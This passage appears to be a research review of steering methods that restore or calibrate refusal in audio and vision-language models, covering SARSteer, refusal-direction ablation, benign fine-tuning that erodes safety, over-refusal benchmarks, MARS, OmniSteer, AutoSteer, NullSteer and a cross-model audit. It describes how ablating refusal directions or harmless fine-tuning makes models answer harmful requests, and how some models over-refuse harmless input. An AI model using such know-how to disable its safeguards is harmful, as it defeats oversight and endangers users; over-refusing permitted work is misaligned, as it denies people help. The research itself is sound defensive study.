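SARSteer, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, runs each harmful spoken request twice. In one run, the sentence "I cannot assist with that" follows the typed instruction. In the other it is absent:

v = mean(harmful speech with typed refusal) − mean(harmful speech)

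The recording is the same in both runs, so much of what is specific to the speech should cancel out. The next step removes the part of v that lies along the main directions in which harmless requests vary. Principal component analysis of 100 harmless spoken requests gives ten such directions, which form the columns of a matrix U:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

h′ = h + 0.1 v⊥

Suppose v is (3, 4, 2) and harmless requests vary mainly along the first axis. Then v⊥ is (0, 4, 2), and the model adds (0, 0.4, 0.2) to every state, whether the request is harmful or not.

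The removal step therefore does not switch off steering for harmless requests. Lin and colleagues argue that it makes steering ineffective on these requests, because their refusal score should depend mostly on the directions that U contains. This assumes that the directions in which harmless states vary are also the ones that affect refusal, which may not be true. As a check, the researchers showed that v⊥ has a higher dot product with harmful states than with harmless ones. But the effect of adding a fixed vector depends on how the later layers respond to it, which this dot product does not measure. Their ablation test is better evidence. Without the removal step, the model gave harmful answers at a similar rate but was worse at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

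For three newer models, refusal rates on the 250 test pairs follow from the scores that Lin and colleagues report:

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Matched harmless speech refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.6% → 61.2% | 0.0% → 0.8% | 42.0% → 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 91.6% → 89.6% | 1.0% → 1.6% | 7.2% → 5.2% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 43.2% → 39.2% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 34.0% → 30.0% |

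Only Qwen2.5-Omni refused harmful speech clearly more often. The other two models refused slightly less often, so their small reductions in harmful answers must have come from harmless replies that were not refusals.

The results were better in the study's two main models. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, and the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless speech grew from 40 to 60 percentage points. In Kimi-Audio, the gap grew from 23 to 78 points. A lower refusal threshold alone would not normally widen the gap this much, so steering seems to have helped these models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A written safety prompt, by contrast, narrowed the gap in Qwen2-Audio to 26 points, raising refusals from 62.0% to 90.0% for harmful speech and from 21.6% to 63.6% for harmless speech. SARSteer also narrowed the gap in some models, from 14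 points to 6 in MiDashengLM, and by about 3 points in Qwen3-Omni and 4 in Voxtral.

These refusal rates are approximate. Without steering, Qwen2-Audio appears to refuse 62.0% of harmful questions and to answer 51.6% of them harmfully, which adds up to more than 100%. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "avoid" and "it's important to note", which also occur in ordinary answers. The judge model also made errors in a check of 500 replies, labelling 43 as unsafe that people considered safe. All 43 began with a refusal.

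Lin and colleagues also computed v from harmless spoken requests. Harmful answers then fell to 27.6% in Qwen2-Audio and 6.8% in Kimi-Audio, so v does not depend on harmful speech and probably reflects the typed refusal more than the danger of the request. Both versions of v come from runs that include speech and act on the hidden states of spoken requests, so SARSteer's success is evidence against the claim that these states cannot be steered. The results suggest instead that adding a typed refusal provides a cleaner contrast than comparing refused questions with answered ones.

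### Removing the direction at different stages

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) investigated which stage of an audio model refusal depends on. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones from the same area, such as a request to write malware with a question about how specialists contain it, and converted them all to synthetic speech. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at several stages, then removed it from one stage at a time, at every position. They tested most models on categories of harm that they had not used to compute the direction.

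Their measure is the first-token margin. It compares the openings that usually begin a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", with those that usually begin an answer, such as "Sure" and "Here":

G = ln(P_refusal / P_compliance)

P_refusal and P_compliance are the total probabilities of the two sets of openings. If they are 90% and 10%, the margin G is ln 9, or about 2.2. A margin of 0 means the two sets are equally likely.

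In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, whose backbone has 28 layers, removing the direction had these effects on harmful speech:

| Where the direction was removed | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 16, the removal lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Refusal openings went from roughly 940 times as likely as compliant ones to slightly less likely than them. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. The effect was largest in layers 15 to 18, a little over halfway through the backbone. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that safety verdicts about images, which are not the same as refusals, reached the last position at a similar relative depth.

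Despite the result at the projector, the audio does affect the margin, which fell by 4.7 in a test of 16 recordings when the encoder's entire output was set to zero. The projector outputs a sequence of sounds or word-like pieces, and the backbone may have to combine them before a harmful request can be recognized. For the same reason, we would not expect to find a refusal direction in a text model's table of word vectors. Foo and Lee also computed the projector's direction from an average over the whole recording, so they could easily have missed information at particular positions.

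The refusal-related signal seems to be largely the same for speech and text. For spoken requests, removing the direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of removing the speech-derived direction. For typed requests, removing the speech-derived direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text-derived one. Adding the speech-derived direction to harmless speech raised the margin by 7.24, while adding random directions lowered it by 0.24. These results are direct evidence against Lin and colleagues' diagnosis, because Qwen2.5-Omni is also one of the models they studied. However, Foo and Lee measured only the first word here, so the results do not establish that the model would have gone on to refuse.

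The size of the effect depends heavily on which harmless requests are used. Foo and Lee generated theirs from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands, so the direction may partly encode phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests from XSTest, removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 1.79 instead of 7.10. That was still far more than the 0.03 at layer 8, so the evidence is stronger for where the margin depends on the direction than for how much.

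The experiment also illustrates why a successful probe does not identify a cause. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but removing it there had little effect. Later layers may have rebuilt the signal. Removing the directions in layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect on its own.

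### From the first word to the whole answer

In the other models, too, the backbone mattered far more than the projector or its equivalent. Similar changes in the margin nevertheless had very different effects on the replies:

| Model | Margin before | Change after removal | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
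| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Part of the explanation may be that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 would still favour a refusal after the change, since subtracting it from their starting margins leaves about 5.4 and 2.2 respectively. These figures are only a rough guide because the two columns come from separate runs. They also do not explain why Voxtral, with the lowest remaining margin, gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen2.5-Omni.

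Even when the first word changes, the answer may not be harmful. A reply that begins with "To" can go on to explain how to stay safe, and one that begins with "Here" can offer a legal alternative. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judge's reading of the full reply in only 70% of cases after the removal, when most margins were close to zero. Across replies with and without the removal, the two matched in 97% of cases where the margin was above 3 or below −3. The margin is therefore useful for measuring how strongly a model leans towards refusal, but researchers have to read the replies to find out whether the model became less safe.

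### Losing refusal through harmless training

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, gave Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni extra training on ordinary spoken questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They tested each model before and after the training on the same 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, read aloud. Because the requests were the same, any difference between the two tests comes from the changed weights, whereas the modality-induced shift compares two inputs to one model.

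The researchers suspected that training on recordings close to harmful requests would increase harmful answers the most. When they trained Kimi-Audio on the quarter of recordings whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%, compared with 5.4% after training on a random quarter. In the other models, the largest increases with the same set of questions were from 7.7% to 32.1% in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.2% to 37.7% in Qwen2.5-Omni. Overall scores on a general reasoning test fell by at most 5.3 points in the versions they checked, so the models kept most of their general reasoning ability.

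The results varied widely between similar settings. Training Kimi-Audio on the half of the recordings closest to harmful requests gave 27.5% harmful answers, and training on a random three quarters gave 32.7%. Training on the closest quarter with café noise added gave only 1.0%. Harmless training can clearly damage refusal, but repeated runs would be needed to establish how much closeness to harmful requests matters.

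Roh and colleagues conclude that the trained models still detect harm but no longer refuse. Their main argument is that the audio encoder stayed frozen, so a recording produces exactly the same encoder output before and after training. This proves that the change in behaviour comes from the backbone, the only part they trained, and that no information about the request was lost in the encoder.

It does not prove that the backbone still recognises the harm. An encoder may represent the sounds of a dangerous request accurately without representing that the request is dangerous. Similarly, a text model's table of word vectors could stay fixed during training while later layers became worse at judging requests. To test recognition, researchers would have to look for a harm signal in the backbone before and after training, or ask the trained model whether each request could cause harm. Zhao and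 colleagues found that such a signal survived retraining in text models, which makes it plausible that the backbones of audio models also still recognise harm.

Roh and colleagues measured refusal inside the backbone. They computed a direction by comparing requests that the original model had refused with requests it had answered, then measured the trained models' states along it. In layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average fell from about 186 to between 8 and 34. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37. The Qwen2.5-Omni result is weak because the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests, leaving a single example on one side of the comparison. The original Audio Flamingo 3 had answered 40. A trained model might also represent refusal along a new direction, which this method would miss.

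The results also depended on whether the training questions were spoken or typed. After training on typed versions of the same questions, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 2.1% of spoken requests, compared with 20.2% after training on speech. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on typed questions led to more harmful answers than training on spoken ones, 16.4% against 9.4%. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the projector in Audio Flamingo 3, which they think places speech far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. This would fit the idea that speech states fall outside the range of safety training, but a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways cannot establish it.

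The researchers tested two remedies. One was to train on the recordings farthest from harmful requests. In Audio Flamingo 3, this reduced the share of harmful answers from the original 7.7% to between 1.4% and 6.0%. In Kimi-Audio, it worked when they selected recordings by meaning, but not reliably when they selected by sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of harmful answers still rose from 0.2% to between 1.7% and 10.8%.

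The other remedy is a system prompt that tells the trained model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers tried it on one badly affected version of each model:

| Model | Harmful answers without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.6% | 0.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1% | 0.6% |

The results with the prompt show that the trained models can still refuse. If the models also kept answering harmless requests under the same prompt, that would be good evidence that they recognise harm, because they would have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But the results cover only harmful requests, so the models may have refused nearly everything. Wei and colleagues found that vision models recognise harm without refusing it, but the weights of those models never changed, so the finding does not settle whether the trained models recognise harm.

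### When background sounds make a request harmless

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite error. It combines speech that sounds harmful by itself with background sounds that make it innocent, such as those of a game, a kitchen or an emergency response. It has 50 background scenes with ten spoken requests each, and variations in voice bring the total to 3,000 recordings. In a sample of 50, human annotators judged 92.0% of the requests harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

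All 12 models refused some of the harmless recordings, at rates from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the researchers added a typed description of the background, average over-refusal fell in every model. This suggests that the models could use the context when it was written out, but it does not show whether they had failed to detect the sounds or had detected them without connecting them to the request. SSU-Bench used perception questions to distinguish between these possibilities for images.

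Telling a model to analyse the background and the request before replying also reduced over-refusal, from 43.0% to 18.0% in GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% in Gemini 3 Flash. These figures do not include harmful requests, so part of the improvement may be a higher refusal threshold. A safety prompt increased over-refusal, in some cases to 100%, which is a reason to test the system prompt of Roh and colleagues on harmless speech before relying on it.

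Yang, Chun and colleagues then tried to reduce over-refusal by steering MiMo-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini. They computed a difference between average states at the last position and subtracted it from every request:

h′ = h − [mean(refused) − mean(answered)]

Their description doesn't make clear whether they grouped the requests by the model's response or by the presence of background sounds. If they grouped them by background sounds, the direction could encode those sounds as well as refusal.

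Steering lowered over-refusal, but it also lowered correct refusals of the same speech without the background. The benchmark's combined score, the harmonic mean of the correct refusal rate and the share of harmless requests not refused, fell too. This score can fall even if the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Suppose a model refuses 82% of harmful requests and 18% of harmless ones, which gives a score of 82. Under the signal detection formulas, raising the refusal threshold by half a standard deviation reduces these rates to about 66% and 8%, which lowers the score to 77 without changing d′.

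Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that steering had a similar limitation with images, and they got better results by strengthening attention to selected parts of the picture. A comparable experiment with speech would strengthen attention to the positions that carry the background sounds and check whether over-refusal falls while correct refusals remain.

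## Steering other modalities with refusal directions taken from text

Harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful images or videos, so a refusal direction computed from text would be useful if it also worked on other kinds of input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing such a direction weakened the model's tendency to begin its replies to harmful speech with a refusal. D'Incà and colleagues found that strengthening such a direction makes models refuse unsafe images and videos, but can also make them refuse harmless images. They designed MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering) to prevent these mistaken refusals.

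They computed the direction from 100 malicious and 100 ordinary typed instructions, keeping only the malicious ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B to caption images from ViSU, a set of about 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. In this first test they steered one layer at a time:

h′ = h + α (h · d̂) d̂

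Here d̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The formula multiplies the state's existing reading instead of adding a fixed vector. With α = 1, a reading of 3 becomes 6 and −3 becomes −6.

In most layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries over to images. But steering also made the models refuse many safe images. At layer 10, Gemma 3 refused to caption 96.4% of them. Higher values of α generally led to more refusals of both safe and unsafe images, and to lower scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU question set. Gemma 3 tolerated little steering, and its safety was already getting worse at α = 2.

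### Why safe images look like refusals

D'Incà and colleagues traced the false alarms to the image states. In all three models, the states of safe and unsafe images had similar cosines with d̂. This was clearest in Gemma 3, where even safe images pointed noticeably towards refusal. Steering that multiplies a state's existing component along d̂ will therefore push nearly every image the same way.

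A model can have a positive reading and still answer. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe images. The reading is measured from zero, which has no special meaning for the model, and the boundary between answering and refusing may lie much higher. Zou and colleagues found that images move LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 towards the safe side, but they measured the change from a text-only version of the same request. This difference in reference point makes the two results easier to reconcile.

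To find a better reference point, D'Incà and colleagues used randomly coloured images that show nothing in particular. They averaged the states of 128 such images and subtracted this average, μ, from the state of each real image:

h_c = h − μ

The separation score is the average cosine with d̂ for unsafe images minus the average for safe ones. Without re-centring, this score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models. Re-centring raised it in all three.

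The rise overstates what subtraction can do, because subtracting the same μ from every state leaves the distance between safe and unsafe images along d̂ unchanged. Removing a large component that all images share shortens the states, and because a cosine divides by the length of the state, the same distance then produces a larger difference in cosine. Re-centring does change the position of zero. If typical readings are 6 for safe images, 9 for unsafe ones and 7 for coloured ones, subtracting 7 gives −1 for safe images and 2 for unsafe ones, so the sign now distinguishes the two groups.

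### How MARS chooses the push

MARS uses those signs to decide which inputs to steer. In the chosen layer, it works as follows:

1. Subtract μ from the state to get h_c.
2. Take the reading h_c · d̂. If it is zero or negative, leave the state alone.
3. If it is positive, measure the distance from h_c to the average state of refused text requests and to that of answered ones. Call the shorter distance r.
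4. Move the original state by r along d̂.

Suppose d̂ is (1, 0) and the coloured images average (7, 1). A safe image's state of (6, 5) becomes (−1, 4) after re-centring, so MARS leaves it unchanged. An unsafe image's state of (9, 5) becomes (2, 4). If the re-centred text averages are (5, 0) for refused requests and (−3, 0) for answered ones, the unsafe image's re-centred state is 5 from the refused average and about 6.4 from the answered one. MARS therefore adds (5, 0) to the original state, giving (14, 5).

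MARS uses the subtraction only to choose the push, which it then adds to the original state. Unlike the corrections of Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, it therefore does not remove the general effect of including an image. That effect differs between models, since a blank image makes some stricter and others looser.

The method also adapts less than its description suggests. The published formula multiplies d̂ by the reading and then divides by the length of the result, which cancels the reading. An image with a reading barely above zero therefore gets the full push, so the gate is either fully on or off. The distance r is meant to keep steered states within the range that the text data covers, but it includes differences at right angles to d̂, while the whole push runs along d̂. In the example, the re-centred reading ends at 7, past the average of 5 for refused text. The overshoot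 could be much larger in a space of thousands of dimensions.

MARS chooses its layer with three scores, all computed without unsafe images. For these it uses a second set of typed requests, 100 harmful and 100 harmless:

- how closely a refusal direction computed from the second set matches the first
- how often a request from the second set lies nearer to the correct text average
- how far its harmless requests lie, on average, on the safe side of the midpoint between the two averages

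MARS rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the layers and picks the layer with the highest total. This was layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-VL, layer 26 in Gemma 3 and layer 25 in InternVL3.5. In that layer, it steers every input position and the first token of the reply, but no later tokens.

### Results with images and video

The table gives results before and after steering with MARS. The refusal rates are for captioning ViSU images, and a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a standard phrase such as "I cannot".

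| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

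Steering raised refusals of unsafe images by 25 to 68 points and refusals of safe images by at most 10. The models differ more on the signal detection scale than in these raw changes. By the formulas given earlier, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 1.9 in Molmo2 and from 2.0 to 2.8 in Qwen3-VL, so these models became clearly better at telling unsafe images from safe ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, d′ hardly changes, and most of the gain comes from a lower refusal threshold. These estimates are rough because the unsteered models refused very few safe images. A lower threshold may still be useful when a model starts out refusing almost nothing.

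Qwen3.5's accuracy fell by 12.6 points on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers on MMMU. It refused to caption only 0.6% of safe images. Ordinary captioning is evidently too easy a test of over-refusal, since a model that passes it may still lose accuracy on exam questions.

Re-centring matters more than the gate. When D'Incà and colleagues skipped the subtraction but kept the rest of the method, the refusal rates were:

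| Model | Safe images, re-centred | Safe images, not re-centred | Unsafe images, re-centred | Unsafe images, not re-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 43.3% | 26.4% |
| Molmo2 8B | 7.3% | 99.2% | 68.1% | 97.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.3% | 63.9% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.2% | 14.8% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.6% | 5.3% | 51.1% | 66.4% |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused nearly everything. Qwen3-VL separated safe from unsafe images about as well without re-centring (d′ of roughly 3.1) as with it (roughly 2.8), so re-centring mostly made that model refuse less often. Eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128. Removing the gate, which lets MARS push apparently safe inputs away from refusal, barely changed refusal rates but lowered most models' MMMU-Pro scores by one or two points.

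Captioning has another weakness as a safety test, because describing a violent picture doesn't necessarily help anyone do harm. D'Incà and colleagues also used images from HADES, paired with a neutral question about how to perform the activity shown. The five models refused between 17% and 65% of these requests without steering and between 59% and 99.5% with it. In InternVL3.5, the refusal rate reached 88.3%, but a judge model rated only 79.8% of replies as safe. At least 8.5% of replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe, so either the model went on to help or the judge was wrong.

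The direction also worked on video, although D'Incà and colleagues had used no video to compute it. With unsafe videos and innocuous questions, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5 and from 28.8% to about 68% in Molmo2. In InternVL3.5 they rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%, despite its large gain on images. The test included no harmless videos, so it can't show how much of the increase came from a lower threshold for refusing.

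Text directions unrelated to safety can also transfer. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that vectors for ideas such as counting and spatial relations, taken from a text backbone and added to a vision-language model's hidden states, improved results by 34.2% on counting tasks and 15.8% on spatial reasoning. The refusal direction may therefore transfer because of a general overlap in how the backbone processes text and images, rather than anything particular to refusal.

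### A shared direction that loses strength

Models that accept images, audio and video raise the question of whether a single refusal direction can work for all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*. Their dataset, AdvBench-Omni, varies the form of a request separately from its meaning, which they call modality-semantics decoupling. Many benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench, change both at once. When only the form changes, a drop in refusal has to come from the form.

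The researchers found that the models were considerably more vulnerable to some forms of input, and they linked this to a weakening of the refusal signal in the middle layers, which they call "mid-layer dissolution". The refusal vector, the difference between the two groups of states, becomes shorter in those layers. They also found a refusal direction common to all the input types, which suggests that the signal keeps its direction even as it weakens.

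Such a loss resembles the compression that Guo and colleagues reported. Steering every request by the same amount cannot widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the layer where the steering is applied, so the amount has to depend on the request.

To extract the shared direction, the researchers used singular value decomposition. For a set of vectors r₁, r₂, …, this method finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises

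(r₁ · v)² + (r₂ · v)² + …

Suppose text, images and audio give the refusal vectors (4, 1), (4, −1) and (2, 0). For v = (1, 0), the sum of squared projections is 16 + 16 + 4 = 36, which is the maximum. For v = (0, 1), it is 2. The method returns (1, 0), the part that all three vectors share, and drops the second coordinate, where text and images disagree. Because the basic form of the method does not subtract the average of the vectors first, it avoids the problem with the principal component in CMRM, which could miss what the shifts had in common. It does not determine the sign of v, so someone still has to check whether v or −v leads to refusal.

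The resulting steering method, OmniSteer, adds small trained networks called adapters, which set the strength of the intervention for each input:

h′ = h + λ(h) v

The strength λ now depends on the state h. An adapter can steer harmful requests strongly and harmless ones hardly at all, which widens the gap between them. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* reports that OmniSteer raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2%. It also reports that OmniSteer preserved general abilities across all the input types, although that is not a test of over-refusal.

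The shared direction is further evidence against Lin and colleagues' claim that steering developed for text models fails with audio because the hidden states are too different. It is weaker evidence that the direction can be found from text alone, because a decomposition can draw on every input type. MARS tests more directly whether text alone is enough for images and video.

### Deciding when to intervene

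*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSteer, which protects harmless inputs with a separate detector. To choose which layer the detector uses, the researchers pair toxic and safe requests with similar wording and compute the difference between the model's states for each pair. They choose the layer where these differences point in the most similar directions. The detector, a small network, uses the state in that layer to estimate the probability that a request is toxic. AutoSteer changes the model's word scores to favour a refusal only if this estimate exceeds 0.5.

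In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this cut the rate of harmful replies on VLSafe from 60.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy on a test of questions about real-world photographs stayed at 61.8%. The results depend on the detector, though. In Chameleon, another vision-language model, no layer allowed reliable detection when the harm was only in the image. AutoSteer lowered the rate of harmful replies to such requests from 52.0% to 43.7%, while the same refusal mechanism without a detector lowered it to 29.3%. The model could still have refused many of the requests that AutoSteer let through, so detection was the limiting factor. When Park and colleagues tried lower thresholds, attacks succeeded less often, but usefulness also fell.

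NullSteer needs no yes-or-no decision. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, collect the states of harmless image-and-text requests and build a matrix P that removes every direction in which those states lie. The update is

h′ = h + λ Δ P h

The matrix Δ turns what remains of a state after applying P into a push towards refusal. If the harmless examples have the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), P keeps only the third coordinate. A harmful state of (2, 1, 3) then becomes (0, 0, 3), which Δ converts into a push. A harmless state of (5, 2, 0) becomes zero, so it gets no push.

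On MiniGPT-4, NullSteer cut the attack success rate of images optimised to defeat refusal from 53.6% to 7.3% in the hardest setting, while the score on harmless but alarming requests from XSTest went from 87.6% to 87.8%. These are good results, but the mathematical guarantee explains less of them than the paper suggests, because it covers only harmless states that are combinations of the examples. Zhu and colleagues found that usefulness stopped improving at about eight examples, and eight vectors span at most eight of the several thousand dimensions. Almost any new harmless request will therefore have a component outside that subspace. If NullSteer leaves such requests alone, the main reason must be that the learned matrix Δ responds weakly to them, which the guarantee does not ensure.

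### Restored refusal and its cause

If a model refuses again while the image is still in the input, the layers after the intervention must still be able to produce a refusal, so the image cannot have disabled refusal altogether. MARS received no labels for unsafe images, so in the models where d′ rose, the information it used to distinguish them from safe ones must already have been in the hidden states.

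Neither result shows that the image had disturbed the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of its state add up to more than 5. A typed request gives (4, 3), so the model refuses. An image changes the state to (4, 0), so the model answers. Steering then adds (3, 0), which gives (7, 0), and the model refuses again. Steering restored the refusal by raising the first coordinate, even though the image had lowered only the second.

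Something similar may happen with MARS. Image states in Gemma 3 already had high readings along the refusal direction, so the push seems unlikely to be restoring something that an image alone had removed.

MARS also repaired failures that had different causes. In the HADES test, the models had refused 77% to 97% of requests when the same images came with the original harmful instructions. Refusal dropped when D'Incà and colleagues replaced those instructions with a neutral question, so the change in wording caused the drop. LLaVA-1.5-13B already had weak safety training, and refused only 33% of the malicious typed instructions used to compute its refusal direction. MARS still raised its refusal rate by 32 points on HADES and 28 on unsafe ViSU images. The success of MARS therefore doesn't show whether a model failed to refuse because the harmful words were missing, because its safety training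 was weak, or because of the image itself.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that removing one safety-related direction from text models nearly eliminated refusals on two kinds of harmful request, but left refusal rates of about 30% to 50% on requests that models decline for reasons other than safety. Those refusals must involve other directions. An image could therefore weaken one route to refusal while steering strengthens another, and counting refusals would not show whether steering had repaired the original route.

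To identify the cause, researchers have to measure what the input changed and then intervene on that change. For mid-layer dissolution, they could restore the refusal vector only to the length it has when the same requests are typed. The shrinkage would be a good explanation if refusal then returned to its typed rate and equally large changes along other directions did not have this effect. OmniSteer's success does not show that shrinkage is the cause, because an adapter trained to produce refusals may push well past that length. Wei and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause in LLaVA-1.5-7B, because they measured a movement and then tested both removing and adding it.

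## Comparing steering methods under equal conditions

The steering methods covered so far were tested in separate studies with different models, requests, layers and strengths, so their published results do not show which works best. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared five interventions under one protocol. It tested them at an early, a middle and a late layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B, for a total of 15 combinations of model and layer. The harmful requests came from FigStep, HADES, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV, another benchmark of attacks with images.

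### Five interventions and their signs

One intervention is just an instruction to ignore the image. The other four subtract a vector from the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h − ‖Δh‖ û

Here Δh is the request's own shift when a benign image accompanies it, and û is a direction of length 1. The push is therefore equally long for all four, and only û differs:

| Name in the audit | Where û points |
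|---|---|
| Mean image shift | From states without an image to states with a benign image |
| "CMRM-like" | Apparently from refused text requests to answered ones |
| "ShiftDC-like" | From the average shift with a benign image to the average shift with a harmful one |
| Random control | Anywhere, drawn anew for each request |

The audit's "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like" vectors do not match the methods they are named after. Liu and colleagues' CMRM subtracts, in every layer, the shift that a meaningless image causes, and it does not compare refused requests with answered ones. The mean image shift is therefore the closest match to CMRM in the audit, and poor results for the "CMRM-like" vector are not evidence against CMRM. The "ShiftDC-like" vector does not use the text-based safety axis on which ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, depends.

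Yin and colleagues also don't specify the sign of the "CMRM-like" vector, describing it only as a difference between refused and answered requests. It almost certainly points towards answering, because subtracting it raised refusals by 17 percentage points on average.

Giving all vectors equal length is a fair way to compare their directions, but it can stretch a vector far outside its natural range. In layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts for benign and harmful images had a cosine of 0.95. If both shifts have length 1, their difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32. Stretching this difference to length 1 moves the model's state about three times as far as the gap between the two shifts. The audit therefore tests whether a direction can restore refusal, not how well a published method works at its own strength.

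### Subtracting the image shift in LLaVA

The main example is layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 63 harmful requests that Yin and colleagues had not used to compute the direction:

| Condition | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Text only | 100% |
| With a harmful image | 15.9% |
| With the image, mean image shift subtracted | 61.9% |
| With the image, random direction subtracted | 15.9% |

The mean image shift clearly beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations, or in 11 under a stricter test that corrects for the 15 comparisons. In every model the gain was larger in later layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 6 points at layer 8, 46 at layer 16 and 69 at layer 24.

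The corrected model could still use the image, so the correction didn't work by hiding the image from it. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 33.2% right without the image, 68.9% with it, and 68.4% with both the image and the correction at layer 16.

It may, however, do more than undo the image's effect. The shifts that harmful images caused in this layer had an average cosine of 0.62 with the mean direction, so only about 62% of their length lay along it. Subtracting the full length of the benign shift overshoots the text-only state along this direction, unless harmful images moved the states about 1.6 times as far as benign ones. Yin and colleagues also varied the strength of the push, using 40 requests:

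| Share of the full length subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 10% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The paper describes a plateau around full length, but refusals keep rising beyond it. Most of the gain comes at strengths that probably push the states past where they were without an image, so part of it may come from moving them towards refusal rather than from undoing the image's effect.

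At full length, the same model and layer also gave different refusal rates across tests, with 61.9% in the main test, 34.9% in the comparison of all five interventions and 32.5% here. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop from 61.9% to 34.9% to the comparison's inclusion of requests used to compute the direction. But those requests should respond at least as well as new ones, and the refusal rate without correction was 15.9% in both tests. Refusals rose every time, but the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of about two.

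### What a random direction rules out

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the image shift, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero. The control therefore shows that not every push of this length restores refusal, but it leaves open whether many other directions would work as well.

Pushes of equal length can also affect the model by very different amounts. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the random push barely changed how closely the model's scores for the first word of its reply matched the text-only scores (a cosine of 0.81 instead of 0.82). It seems to have had little effect of any kind, which makes it a weak control.

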